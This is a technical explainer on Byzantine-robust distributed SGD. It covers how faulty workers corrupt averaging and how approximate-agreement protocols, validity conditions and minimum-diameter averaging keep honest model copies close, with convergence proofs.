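# Approximate agreement in Byzantine-robust distributed SGD: how the averaging rounds work and how convergence is proved

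## What goes wrong in distributed SGD when some workers are faulty?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. Distributed SGD spreads the work over many machines, called workers, and combines their results in every step, usually by averaging them. A single worker that sends wrong numbers can ruin the average. Byzantine-robust distributed SGD aims to produce a good model even when some workers crash, miscalculate or attack the others. If a trusted central machine combines the results, it has to filter out bad inputs. Without one, every worker keeps its own copy of the model, and the honest workers' copies can also drift apart. Approximate agreement, a family of message-exchange procedures from distributed computing, brings these copies back together.

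### SGD on one machine and on many

For this purpose a model is a vector θ of d numbers, its parameters. A loss function ℒ(θ) measures how badly the model does on the data. The gradient ∇ℒ(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Iteration t computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where gₜ is an estimate of the gradient and the positive number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

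An exact gradient requires a pass over the whole dataset. SGD estimates it from a small random sample, called a mini-batch. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) motivates this with a training set that consists of ten copies of one smaller set. A full-gradient method then needs ten times as much computation per step and gains no extra information, while an SGD step takes the same computation as before. Real data are rarely exact duplicates, but they are often redundant enough for the same argument to apply. The random error of the mini-batch estimate is called gradient noise. Its variance is at most some σ² for one data point and at most σ²/b for a batch of b independent points.

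In the common distributed version, which Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, set out step by step, a server holds θ. It sends θₜ to n workers, worker i returns a gradient gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ computed on its own data, and the server applies the average:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (1/n) Σᵢ gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

If the workers' errors are independent, the noise in the average has variance at most σ²/n, which is one reason for adding workers.

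However, whoever controls the server controls the model. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the example of a hospital or bank that wants to train a model across its branches without trusting any one machine. In a serverless design, worker i stores its own copy θ⁽ⁱ⁾ of the model and exchanges vectors directly with other workers. In *FedSharp* (2026), for example, the workers form a ring, and each in turn updates its model and sends it to the next few workers.

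### Faults and delays

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in which generals surround a city, communicate only by messenger and have traitors among them. The paper addresses a kind of failure that engineers often overlooked, in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of a system.

In distributed SGD, at most f of the n workers are faulty and at least h = n − f are honest. An honest worker follows the algorithm, while a faulty one may send anything to anyone. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, assume a single adversary that controls all the faulty workers and knows the algorithm and the data, but cannot alter an honest worker's messages or forge their origin. Most real faults are more ordinary. Pinot and Gupta list software bugs, hardware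 crashes, irrelevant or poisoned data, and hacking. A guarantee against the worst case covers all of these, but it requires precautions that would be unnecessary if machines only froze.

In a synchronous network, message delays have a known limit, so a worker that misses the deadline must be faulty. In an asynchronous network, messages arrive eventually but with no such limit, so workers cannot distinguish a slow worker from a crashed one. An honest worker therefore cannot wait for all n messages, because f of them may never come. It waits for only q messages, with q at most h. With n = 10, f = 2 and q = 8, the eight vectors that one worker gathers may include both faulty ones and lack two honest ones, and another worker may lack a different two.

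### What the proofs assume about honest workers

Worker j has its own loss ℒ⁽ʲ⁾ because its data may differ from the other workers' data. Training aims to minimise the average loss of the honest workers, ℒ̄(θ) = (1/h) Σⱼ ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ). For neural networks this function is non-convex, with many local minima, so theorems usually guarantee a point where the gradient of ℒ̄ is small rather than a global minimum. They assume bounds of the following kind for all parameters θ and θ′ and all honest workers j and k.

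| Property | Condition |
|---|---|
| Smoothness, L | ‖∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ) − ∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ′)‖ ≤ L ‖θ − θ′‖ |
| Gradient noise, σ² | E ‖g⁽ʲ⁾ − ∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ)‖² ≤ σ² |
| Heterogeneity, largest difference, K | ‖∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ) − ∇ℒ⁽ᵏ⁾(θ)‖ ≤ K |
| Heterogeneity, mean square, ζ² | (1/h) Σⱼ ‖∇ℒ⁽ʲ⁾(θ) − ∇ℒ̄(θ)‖² ≤ ζ² |

Smoothness means that nearby parameters have similar gradients. Heterogeneity is the difference that remains between workers' gradients when all are computed at the same θ with no sampling error. It matters because an honest worker with unusual data can look much like an attacker.

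The two measures of heterogeneity can differ a great deal. Suppose 99 of 100 honest workers have gradient 0 and the other has gradient 10. Then K is 10, so K² is 100, while the mean squared deviation is only 0.99. In general ζ² is at most K²/2, and K² can be as large as 2hζ², so theorems stated in K are hard to compare directly with theorems stated in ζ². Both bounds are also restrictive assumptions. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, point out that a fixed ζ² fails even for simple least-squares regression, and they allow the bound to grow with the gradient of ℒ̄.

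### One faulty worker controls a plain average

Let workers 1 to n − 1 send vectors v₁, …, vₙ₋₁, and let worker n be faulty. It wants the average to equal some vector u of its own choosing. Setting (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n = u and solving for the last vector gives

vₙ = n·u − (v₁ + … + vₙ₋₁)

and nothing prevents the worker from sending exactly that. With ten workers and one parameter, suppose the nine honest gradients all equal 1. The faulty worker sends −19. The average becomes (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the model climbs the loss at the speed at which it should have descended.

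Unequal weights do not protect against a faulty worker. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single faulty worker n can make any linear combination Σ λᵢvᵢ with non-zero weights equal any vector u. It does this by sending (u − Σ λᵢvᵢ)/λₙ, where the sum is over the other workers. A smaller weight only means that it must send a larger vector. A weight of zero would work, but assigning it requires knowing which worker is faulty. The attacker needs to know the honest vectors to use the exact formula, but can still ruin the average without them by sending a very large vector.

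So the rule has to be non-linear, but one obvious non-linear rule, picking the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, also fails. Blanchard and colleagues show that two faulty workers can defeat it by working together. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the average of all the vectors far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, which the server selects because it minimises the sum of squared distances.

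### Without a server, honest copies drift apart

A trusted server with a good filter would send every worker the same θ. Without the server, each worker filters for itself, and the workers may receive different inputs. Suppose one of four workers is faulty and the honest gradients are 0, 1 and 2. Each honest worker discards the smallest and largest values it has received and averages the other two. The faulty worker sends −100 to the first honest worker, which then averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5. It sends +100 to the second, which averages 1 and 2 to get 1.5. Both results lie within the honest range, so the filter has worked on each machine, but the two steps still differ by 1. If the honest gradients keep that spacing and the attack continues, a learning rate of 0.01 puts the two workers' copies of θ 10 units apart after a thousand iterations. Plain averaging is worse, because the attacker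 can solve the equation above separately for each recipient and set every copy to any value it chooses.

Differences between the workers' copies matter even when each copy is a decent model, because the average of the copies can be much worse. Consider the one-parameter loss (θ² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and +1 and a local maximum at 0. Its gradient is 4θ(θ² − 1). A worker at −1 and a worker at +1 both have zero loss and zero gradient, so neither moves. Their average is 0, where the loss is 1. The gradient is also zero there, so a check on the gradient alone would accept the local maximum. Now suppose two workers are at +1 and one is at −1. The average is 1/3, with loss 64/81 (about 0.79) and gradient −32/27 (about −1.19), but the three workers' own gradients are all zero, so their updates leave the average where it is.

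When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), the average of good models is also a good model. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed for neural networks, and that a gradient computed at one worker's parameters may be irrelevant to another's.

If the loss is L-smooth and no two honest copies are more than Δ apart, each copy lies within Δ of their average, so each worker's gradient differs by at most LΔ from its gradient at that average. For the double-well loss, L = 8 works between −1 and +1, so the gradients at two copies 0.01 apart differ by at most 0.08.

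### Why not make the copies identical?

If all honest workers applied the same rule to the same list of vectors, they would get the same result. Getting them to agree on one list, or on any single value, is the consensus problem, which takes a lot of communication and is impossible to solve in some settings.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if one process may crash, even when the decision is a single bit and the network delivers every message. Their proof finds a starting state from which both decisions are possible, then shows that some order of deliveries can keep both possible for ever. Randomised protocols avoid this result by guaranteeing termination only with probability 1.

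In a synchronous network, consensus is possible but can be slow. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, showed that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds of messages, even if the workers sign their messages and the faulty ones merely fail to pass some on. With f = 33, guaranteed agreement takes at least 34 rounds, and training needs an agreement in every iteration. This bound is for the worst case, and the distributed computing site Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes that randomised synchronous protocols finish in constant expected time. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* presents one that takes 10 rounds on average when the adversary must choose the faulty machines in advance.

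Message size is a stronger objection to consensus than the number of rounds, which is not decisive. In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that replicas would have to exchange and retransmit vectors of several hundred megabytes over a network that is already the bottleneck. Consensus would also still require a filter because, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, machines that have agreed on an update cannot check that its sender computed it from real data.

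Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, objects to letting the workers' copies of the model differ, because without a server nothing resets them and tiny differences can compound. Rules that select some vectors and reject others are also discontinuous, so near a tie a rounding error can swap one selected vector for another. If the rule averages five vectors and the swapped pair differ by 1, the output jumps by 0.2 however small the error was. Gillespie proposes that workers agree exactly on the set of signed inputs but not on their order. This needs no consensus, because the workers merge their sets, which are equal once all messages have arrived. However, an adversary that delays messages can postpone that moment indefinitely, and Gillespie limits the consensus-free claim to a single aggregation over a set that has already converged. Training chains thousands of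 aggregations together, and a worker has to know when to start the next one. Gillespie is still right that drift can compound, so an approximate method has to pull the copies back together repeatedly.

Approximate agreement is probably enough for SGD because its gradients are already inexact. An extra error of LΔ does little harm if it is small compared with the sampling noise. However, noise tends to cancel over many iterations, while an adversary can push in the same direction every time, so Δ should be very small, not just smaller than the noise. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues showed in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986) that honest processes can bring their values as close together as they choose, even in an asynchronous network. Relaxing exact agreement to approximate agreement does not by itself allow more faulty processes, though. Lamport and colleagues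 proved that with unsigned messages, both problems are unsolvable unless more than two-thirds of the processes are honest.

### The two tasks

The distance Δ used above is the parameter spread, or diameter:

Δ(θ) = max ‖θ⁽ʲ⁾ − θ⁽ᵏ⁾‖ over all honest j and k

Some papers instead use the mean-square spread, the average squared distance of the honest copies from their average. In an agreement round, workers exchange vectors once, and then each worker does a local computation. One training iteration may contain several agreement rounds. If the honest workers start an agreement procedure with vectors x⁽ʲ⁾ and end with y⁽ʲ⁾, the shift of the average is ‖ȳ − x̄‖, where bars denote averages over honest workers.

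Any method must shrink the spread of the honest vectors and keep the shift in their average small. Lamport and colleagues required much the same in 1982, namely that the loyal generals agree on one plan and that a few traitors not be able to make it a bad one. Resetting every vector to zero would eliminate the spread but erase everything the model has learned, while having every worker ignore its neighbours would leave the average unchanged but not reduce the spread. Doing both is difficult because a worker that moves towards the others also moves, to some degree, towards whatever the faulty ones sent. It is reasonable to require that the shift be at most a constant times the spread that the honest vectors had beforehand, so that the adversary has no influence over honest workers that already agree.

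## What is approximate agreement, and what does it cost for long vectors?

An approximate agreement protocol must leave any two honest workers with values within a chosen distance ε of each other. It must also satisfy a validity condition, which restricts where the outputs may lie relative to the honest inputs. For one real number per worker, Dolev and colleagues required every output to lie between the smallest and largest honest inputs. The average of the honest workers' values then starts and ends within this range, so it moves by at most the range's width.

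### One number per worker

In each round, every worker sends its value to all the others. It then sorts the n values it holds, including its own, discards the f smallest and the f largest, and averages some or all of the rest. In an example with n = 4 and f = 1, the honest values are 0, 6 and 9. The faulty worker sends −100 to the first honest worker, +100 to the second and 6 to the third.

| Honest worker's value | Sorted list | Values kept | New value |
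|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100, 0, 6, 9 | 0, 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0, 6, 9, 100 | 6, 9 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 0, 6, 6, 9 | 6, 6 | 6 |

The spread falls from 9 to 4.5, and the honest average moves from 5 to 5.5. No worker has to identify the faulty one. The second worker discards an honest 0 along with the +100, and the third keeps the faulty worker's 6, which does no harm because it lies within the honest range.

Discarding the f smallest and f largest values keeps the result within the range of the honest values. If the smallest remaining value were below every honest value, it and the f values discarded below it would be f + 1 values from faulty workers, but there are at most f such workers. The same argument applies to the largest remaining value.

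The spread can shrink slowly if each honest worker averages all the values it keeps (a trimmed mean). Suppose n = 31 and f = 10, and the 21 honest values are ten 0s, ten 1s and one value in between. The faulty workers can send very low values to one honest worker, which then keeps the lowest 11 honest values, and very high values to another, which keeps the highest 11. Their trimmed means differ by 10/11. Dolev and colleagues instead average the smallest kept value and every f-th one after it. Here those are the smallest and largest kept values, and the two results differ by 1/2.

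In general, the sample contains

c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1

values. Two honest workers' lists differ in at most f entries, so the i-th sampled value at one worker is never larger than the (i + 1)-th at another. The gaps between corresponding samples therefore do not overlap, and together they add up to at most the initial spread. Dividing by c shows that the two averages differ by at most 1/c of it. This contraction factor is at most 1/2 whenever n > 3f. It improves when faults are rarer: with n = 31 and f = 3 it is 1/9.

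After R rounds, a spread of Δ₀ has shrunk to at most Δ₀/cᴿ. Reaching a target ε therefore takes

R = ⌈log(Δ₀/ε) / log c⌉

rounds. At a factor of 1/2, going from 9 to 0.01 takes ten rounds, and a millionfold reduction takes 20. The number of faulty workers does not matter as long as n > 3f. In the 34 rounds that exact agreement can require with 33 faulty workers, repeated halving reduces the spread by a factor of 17 billion.

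Dolev and colleagues proved that no algorithm of this form, in which workers use only the latest values, can guarantee a better factor. Workers that also use messages from earlier rounds can do better. *Round and Resilience-Optimal Approximate Agreement on Trees and Block Graphs* (Fuchs, Ghinea and colleagues, 2025) reviews Fekete's lower bound for such protocols, which states that R rounds leave at least (f/(R(n + f)))ᴿ of the initial spread in the worst case. If a quarter of the workers are faulty, the bound allows two rounds to reduce the spread to 1/100 of its initial value, while halving it twice leaves 1/4. Protocols that match the bound's order of growth exist for n > 3f, but they send on the order of n³ messages per round instead of n².

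In an asynchronous network, a worker can wait for only n − f values, so two workers' lists can differ in up to 2f entries. The asynchronous version samples every 2f-th value that survives trimming, and it needs n > 5f to get at least two samples. Abraham, Amit and Dolev later lowered the requirement to n > 3f with a more elaborate message exchange.

### From ranges to convex hulls

The workers could agree on a vector of d parameters by running the protocol on each coordinate separately, but the output can lack a property that all the honest vectors share. Vaidya and Garg (2013) give an example in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. Three honest workers hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), each a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The honest values in every coordinate run from 1/6 to 2/3, so the output (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) is valid coordinate by coordinate,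 but it is not a list of probabilities because its entries add up to 1/2.

Convex validity rules this out by requiring each output to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those inputs, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners.

A worker cannot compute the honest hull because it does not know which vectors are honest. It can compute the safe area of the list S it has received:

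Safe(S) = ⋂ conv(T), over all subsets T of S with |S| − f members.

At least one of these subsets contains only honest vectors, so the safe area lies inside the honest hull. The safe area can be empty, but not if S contains all n vectors and n > (d + 1)f. In that case each subset omits f workers, so any d + 1 subsets together omit at most (d + 1)f. Since n is larger than that, some worker belongs to all d + 1 subsets, and its vector lies in all of their hulls. By Helly's theorem, a finite family of convex sets in d dimensions has a common point if every d + 1 of them have one, so the safe area contains at least one point.

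With fewer workers, convex validity can make agreement impossible. Suppose d = 3, n = 4 and f = 1, and the four workers' vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. All four workers are honest, but each has to allow for a fault in any one of the other three. Leaving out each suspect in turn gives three faces of the tetrahedron, which meet only at the worker's own corner. So no worker can change its vector, and the vectors never get closer. The same thing happens with d + 1 workers in d dimensions, and treating each group of f workers as one extends the argument to larger f.

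In an asynchronous network, another f workers may be too slow to take part, and the rest have to finish without them. If n = (d + 2)f, the rest are then in the same position as the workers at the corners. The exact condition for asynchronous networks is n > (d + 2)f. Both settings also require n > 3f.

Under convex validity, a model with a million parameters needs at least 1,000,002 workers to tolerate one faulty worker in a synchronous network, and at least 1,000,003 in an asynchronous one, so a system with a hundred workers can tolerate none. The convex hull of a hundred vectors has at most 99 dimensions. In a million-dimensional space, almost any faulty vector therefore lies outside it, and an average that gives that vector even a tiny weight is invalid. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) conclude that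 the condition is too strict for the filters used in practice, whose outputs can be useful even when they lie outside the hull.

An output in the hull can also be far from the honest average. If 99 honest workers hold 0 and one holds 10, an output of 10 satisfies convex validity, although the average is 0.1. *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) points out that existing rules for choosing a point in the safe area can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule at approximating the honest average.

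### Making the workers' lists overlap

Two honest workers can reliably move towards each other only if their lists of accepted vectors have enough in common. In a synchronous network, a two-step exchange called consistent broadcast prevents a faulty worker from getting different vectors accepted by different honest workers. Every worker sends its vector to all the others, then sends them a list of the vectors it received. It accepts a vector from worker j only if at least n − f of the lists contain that vector under j's name. Any two groups of n − f workers have at least n − 2f members in common, which is more than f, so at least one of those members is honest. That worker reports the same vector for j to everyone, so two different vectors cannot both be accepted.

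This protection takes a lot of bandwidth. A vector of a million four-byte parameters takes up 4 megabytes. With 20 workers, each worker receives 19 lists of up to 20 vectors, or about 1.5 gigabytes, in the second step of every agreement round.

In an asynchronous network, workers can use the Gather protocol, due to Canetti and Rabin. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, describes it in these steps:

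1. Each worker sends its vector by reliable broadcast, the asynchronous counterpart of consistent broadcast, and waits until it has accepted n − f vectors.
2. It sends out its list of accepted vectors, waits for n − f such lists whose entries it has also accepted itself, and merges them.
3. It sends out the merged list, again waits for n − f of these, and merges them into its final list.

All the final lists then share a common core of at least n − f vectors. Each honest worker merges at least n − 2f lists from honest workers in step 2, so on average an honest worker's list enters at least n − 2f honest merged lists. Since n > 3f, some list enters at least f + 1 of them. A worker that waits for n − f merged lists in step 3 misses at most f, so it receives at least one of those f + 1. The core may include faulty workers' vectors, and no worker knows which vectors belong to it. But any d +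 1 subsets that each drop f vectors still share a member of the core if n − f > (d + 1)f, which is the condition n > (d + 2)f again.

### How fast the vectors converge

A worker may move to any point in its safe area, and the point it chooses determines the contraction factor. Melnyk compares four algorithms with convex validity. The last column below gives the number of rounds needed for a millionfold reduction.

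| Algorithm | Quantity that shrinks | Factor per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaidya and Garg | range of each coordinate | 1 − 1/n | 1,375 if n = 100 |
| Mendes and Herlihy | range of each coordinate | 2^(−1/d) | about 20d |
| MidExtremes | diameter | √(7/8) ≈ 0.935 | 207 |
| BallMidpoint | radius of smallest enclosing ball | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 | 40 |

The first two slow down as workers or dimensions are added. With a factor of 2^(−1/d), a coordinate's range takes d rounds to halve. MidExtremes, from *Fast Multidimensional Asymptotic and Approximate Consensus* (2018), was the first of the four whose factor doesn't depend on the number of workers or dimensions. In the version that tolerates hostile workers, each worker finds the two points of its safe area that are farthest apart and moves to their midpoint. When each worker holds a single number, this halves the spread.

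In BallMidpoint, Melnyk's own algorithm, each worker moves to the centre of the smallest ball that encloses its safe area. In a synchronous network, the subsets that define this area always have n − f members, even if a faulty worker sends nothing and the list S has fewer than n entries. To prove that the algorithm contracts by 1/√2, let P be the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors, and place the centre of that ball at the origin. Worker i's safe area lies inside this ball. Let mᵢ and ρᵢ be the centre and radius of the smallest ball around the safe area.

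All the honest workers' safe areas share some point q. After a consistent broadcast, each worker's list is part of one global list with at most one vector per sender. Every subset of n − f vectors in a local list is also a subset of the global list. A local safe area is therefore an intersection of some of the same hulls, so it contains the global safe area, which is not empty. Since q lies in worker i's safe area,

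‖mᵢ − q‖² ≤ ρᵢ².

The second inequality limits how far off-centre a large safe area can be. If a set lies in a ball of radius P around the origin, and its own smallest enclosing ball has centre mᵢ and radius ρᵢ, then by Pythagoras

‖mᵢ‖² + ρᵢ² ≤ P².

Adding the two inequalities cancels ρᵢ² and gives ‖mᵢ − q‖² + ‖mᵢ‖² ≤ P². The left-hand side equals 2‖mᵢ − q/2‖² + ‖q‖²/2, so

‖mᵢ − q/2‖ ≤ P/√2.

The point q/2 is the same for every worker. All the new vectors therefore lie in one ball of radius P/√2.

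Melnyk also shows that the analysis of this algorithm cannot be improved, using an attack that needs only thirteen workers, four of them faulty. Four honest vectors form a square, and the other five honest vectors are at its centre. Each faulty worker gets a distant vector accepted by only one of the four corner workers, which moves that worker's vector almost to the midpoint of a side. The four midpoints form a smaller, rotated square, on which the attack can be repeated. It is still unknown whether another algorithm can get closer to 1/2, the best factor in one dimension. BallMidpoint keeps the factor 1/√2 in asynchronous networks if it uses Gather instead of consistent broadcast and subsets of |S| − f vectors.

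The factors for MidExtremes and BallMidpoint can't be compared directly, because the first applies to a diameter and the second to a radius. By Jung's theorem, vectors with diameter Δ fit in a ball of radius less than Δ/√2, while two points in a ball of radius r can be up to 2r apart. R rounds of BallMidpoint therefore reduce a diameter Δ to at most √2 · (1/√2)ᴿ · Δ. Over many rounds, the extra factor of √2 adds only one round to the total. But after a single round in high dimension, this bound guarantees almost no reduction in the diameter, whereas MidExtremes guarantees a 6.5% reduction.

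### Boxes and balls

Long vectors rule out convex validity, so a protocol for them has to let outputs leave the honest hull by a limited amount. Box validity requires only that each coordinate stay within its honest range. The output then lies in the smallest box around the honest vectors with sides parallel to the axes, but it may lie outside their hull, as in the probability example. Running the one-dimensional protocol on every coordinate achieves box validity when n > 3f and halves each coordinate's range in every round.

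A box can extend far beyond the vectors that define it. If the smallest ball containing the honest vectors has radius r, Cambus and colleagues show that a point in the box can be up to √d · r from the ball's centre, where d is the number of dimensions. For a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the radius. This overstates the problem for training, because a box that large needs about as many honest vectors as dimensions. With h honest vectors of diameter Δ, the diagonal of the box is at most √(h − 1) · Δ, whatever the vectors' length. In each coordinate, the squared range is at most twice the sum of squared deviations from the average, and summing over the coordinates gives the bound. With twenty honest workers, their average can therefore shift by at most about 4.4 times the initial diameter.

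The box also depends on the choice of axes. Enclosing-ball validity avoids this by requiring outputs to lie in the smallest ball around the honest vectors. This is weaker than convex validity because the ball contains the hull, but Cambus and colleagues found that it is still too strict. When f ≥ d − 1, no aggregation rule can satisfy it with n ≤ (d + 1)f − d workers. For longer vectors, the same counterexample works in a subspace of f + 1 dimensions, so ten faulty workers would require at least 110 workers in total.

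They therefore allow outputs up to c times the radius from the centre of the honest ball, for some constant c. The honest average lies within one radius of the centre, so the output is at most c + 1 radii from that average. A trusted server can achieve some c below √2 whenever n > 2f. Without a server, the workers' vectors also have to converge and stay near the initial ball through all the rounds.

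*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) solves this for n > 3f. Each worker computes the smallest enclosing ball of every subset that could be the honest one. For long vectors these balls may have no common point, so the worker inflates them until they do. The main theorem bounds the inflation needed. If every β balls in a finite family share a point, multiplying all the radii by √(β/(β − 1)) gives the whole family a common point, in any dimension.

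The proof is easiest to see when all the balls have radius R. Let λ be the smallest factor by which they must grow to share a point x. Some of the enlarged balls have x on their boundary, so their centres are at distance λR from x. Some weighted average of the unit vectors from x towards these centres must be zero, because otherwise x could move closer to all of them and a smaller λ would do. That average may involve many balls, but an averaging argument finds β of them, possibly with repeats, whose unit vectors have an average of length at most 1/√β. These balls shared some point y before they grew, so y is within R of each of their centres. Because the centres are spread around x, a point can be that close to all of them only if λ²(1 − 1/β) ≤ 1, which gives the stated factor.

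When n > 3f, any three subsets of n − f workers share a worker, so β is at least 3 and the balls need to grow by a factor of at most √(3/2), or about 22%. Each worker intersects its enlarged balls and moves to the centre of the smallest ball around the intersection. The BallMidpoint argument then holds with √(3/2) · P in place of P, and the contraction factor becomes √3/2 ≈ 0.866.

The honest ball could still drift away over many rounds, even as its radius shrinks. Milentijević and Schmid rule this out by drawing a larger ball around the same centre in each round and showing that each larger ball lies inside the previous one. Every honest vector therefore stays within √6 ≈ 2.45 initial radii of the initial centre. By Jung's theorem, this limits the shift of the average to about 2.44 times the initial spread. These are worst-case values for n just above 3f. With 100 workers and f = 10, the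 contraction factor is 0.75 and the validity constant is 1.60.

The asynchronous version uses Gather and requires n > 4f. Its contraction factor is √15/4 ≈ 0.968 and its validity constant is 2√10 ≈ 6.32. The guarantees are weaker because a worker may not have received every honest vector, so the proof compares the worker's result first with the honest vectors it received and then with the full set. A millionfold reduction takes up to 429 rounds, compared with 97 in the synchronous version.

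### The search over subsets

To compute any of these safe areas, a worker must consider every group of f workers that might be faulty. Vaidya and Garg find a point in the convex safe area with a linear program that has d + (n − f) · C(n, f) variables, where C(n, f) is the number of ways to choose f of the n workers. This grows polynomially with n if f is fixed, but exponentially if f is a fixed share of n. With n = 100 and f = 33, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ groups. Dotan, Stern and Zohar (2022), in *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement*, make the same point about the original algorithms by Mendes, Vaidya and their co-authors.

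Ball inflation removes the dimension from the resilience condition, but it still requires a search over subsets. It even enlarges that search, because the proof also needs the balls around all subsets with more than n − f members. Milentijević and Schmid leave an efficient implementation to future work. With 29 workers, nine of them faulty, each worker would have to intersect about 16.5 million balls in every round. Coordinate-wise agreement tolerates the same nine faults and only has to sort 29 numbers per coordinate. It guarantees that the average shifts by at most 4.4 times the initial spread, compared with 2.44 times for ball inflation, so at this size the search improves the guarantee by less than a factor of two. With 1,000 honest workers, the limits would be 31.6 for coordinate-wise agreement and 2.44 for ball inflation, but the search would be infeasible if a substantial share of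 the workers were faulty.

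## Which averaging rules bring honest workers together without shifting their average far?

A validity condition restricts where each worker's output may lie, but SGD depends mainly on the average of the honest workers. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (2020), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore replaced convex validity with a direct limit on how far that average moves. They call this task averaging agreement and give two asynchronous algorithms for it.

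### Averaging agreement

A protocol for averaging agreement takes the workers' vectors and a whole number N, which sets how close together the outputs must be. Suppose the honest workers start with vectors x⁽ʲ⁾ and end with y⁽ʲ⁾. Whatever the faulty workers do, a deterministic protocol must guarantee

Δ(y) ≤ Δ(x) / 2ᴺ  and  ‖ȳ − x̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(x).

A randomised protocol must satisfy the same bounds in mean square:

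E Δ(y)² ≤ Δ(x)² / 4ᴺ  and  E ‖ȳ − x̄‖² ≤ C² · Δ(x)².

The averaging constant C may depend on n, f and q, but it has to be the same for every N, every set of starting vectors and every attack. Raising N from 1 to 10 makes the outputs 512 times closer but takes more rounds. Because C does not change with N, the adversary cannot shift the average any further.

Any protocol with convex validity satisfies the second inequality with C = 1, because x̄ and ȳ both lie in the honest hull and no two points of the hull are more than Δ(x) apart. The converse is false, because averaging agreement lets outputs leave the hull, and for the same reason it does not need more workers than dimensions. With a small C, it also limits the shift in the average more tightly than convex validity does. When 99 honest workers hold 0 and one holds 10, convex validity allows the average to shift by 9.9, but a protocol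 with C = 0.1 may shift it by at most 1. The size of C matters because C multiplies the heterogeneity K in the convergence theorem of El-Mhamdi and colleagues.

Both of their algorithms repeat one simple round. If a round multiplies the spread by at most ρ < 1 and shifts the average by at most α times the current spread, the total shift is at most

αΔ(x) · (1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = αΔ(x) / (1 − ρ),

so C = α/(1 − ρ) works for any number of rounds.

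### Minimum-diameter averaging

In each round of minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), a worker does the following:

1. It sends its vector to all the others and waits for q vectors.
2. Among all groups of q − f of these vectors, it finds one with the smallest diameter.
3. It moves to the average of that group.

At least q − f of the received vectors are honest, so some group of q − f vectors is entirely honest and has diameter at most Δ. The group of q − f vectors with the smallest diameter therefore has diameter at most Δ too. It contains at most f faulty vectors and at least q − 2f honest ones, and each faulty vector in it lies within Δ of every honest vector in it.

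A worker can still keep a faulty vector that lies outside the honest range. Suppose n = 7, f = 1 and q = 6, and the honest workers hold 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The adversary delays the 5 on its way to one worker and sends that worker −0.9. Dropping −0.9 would leave a group of diameter 4, but dropping the honest 4 leaves one of diameter 3.9, so the worker keeps −0.9, 0, 1, 2 and 3 and moves to their average, 1.02. The mirror image of this attack moves another worker to 3.98. The two workers are then 2.96 apart, compared with an initial spread of 5 among the honest workers. If the adversary had sent −100 instead of −0.9, the worker would have dropped it.

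To bound the spread in general, take the groups that two honest workers select. Count exactly f members of each group as faulty and the other q − 2f as honest. If a group has fewer than f faulty members, count some of its honest ones as faulty, which does not affect the argument. The difference between the two sums then has two parts:

- Each group's honest part holds q − 2f of the h honest vectors, so at most h + 2f − q of them are missing from the other group. The shared vectors cancel. Pairing up the rest gives differences of at most Δ each.
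- The faulty parts form f pairs. If the groups share an honest vector, all the faulty vectors lie within Δ of it, so each pair differs by at most 2Δ.

Adding these up and dividing by q − f gives the contraction factor, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues write as 1 − ε̃:

1 − ε̃ = (4f + h − q) / (q − f).

A worker can safely wait for q = h = n − f vectors, which makes the factor 4f/(n − 2f). The factor is below 1 when n ≥ 6f + 1, and any two groups then share an honest vector. It is 4/5 when n = 7f and 1/2 when n = 10f.

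The shift has two causes. Let a be the average of the honest vectors in a worker's group. The faulty members pull the group's average at most f/(q − f) · Δ away from a. The true honest average x̄ also includes the h + 2f − q honest vectors outside the group, which pull it at most (h + 2f − q)/h · Δ away from a. One round therefore has

α = f/(q − f) + (h + 2f − q)/h.

Dividing by ε̃ and putting the terms over a common denominator gives the published constant:

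C = [(2f + h − q)q + (q − 2f)f] / [h(q − f)ε̃].

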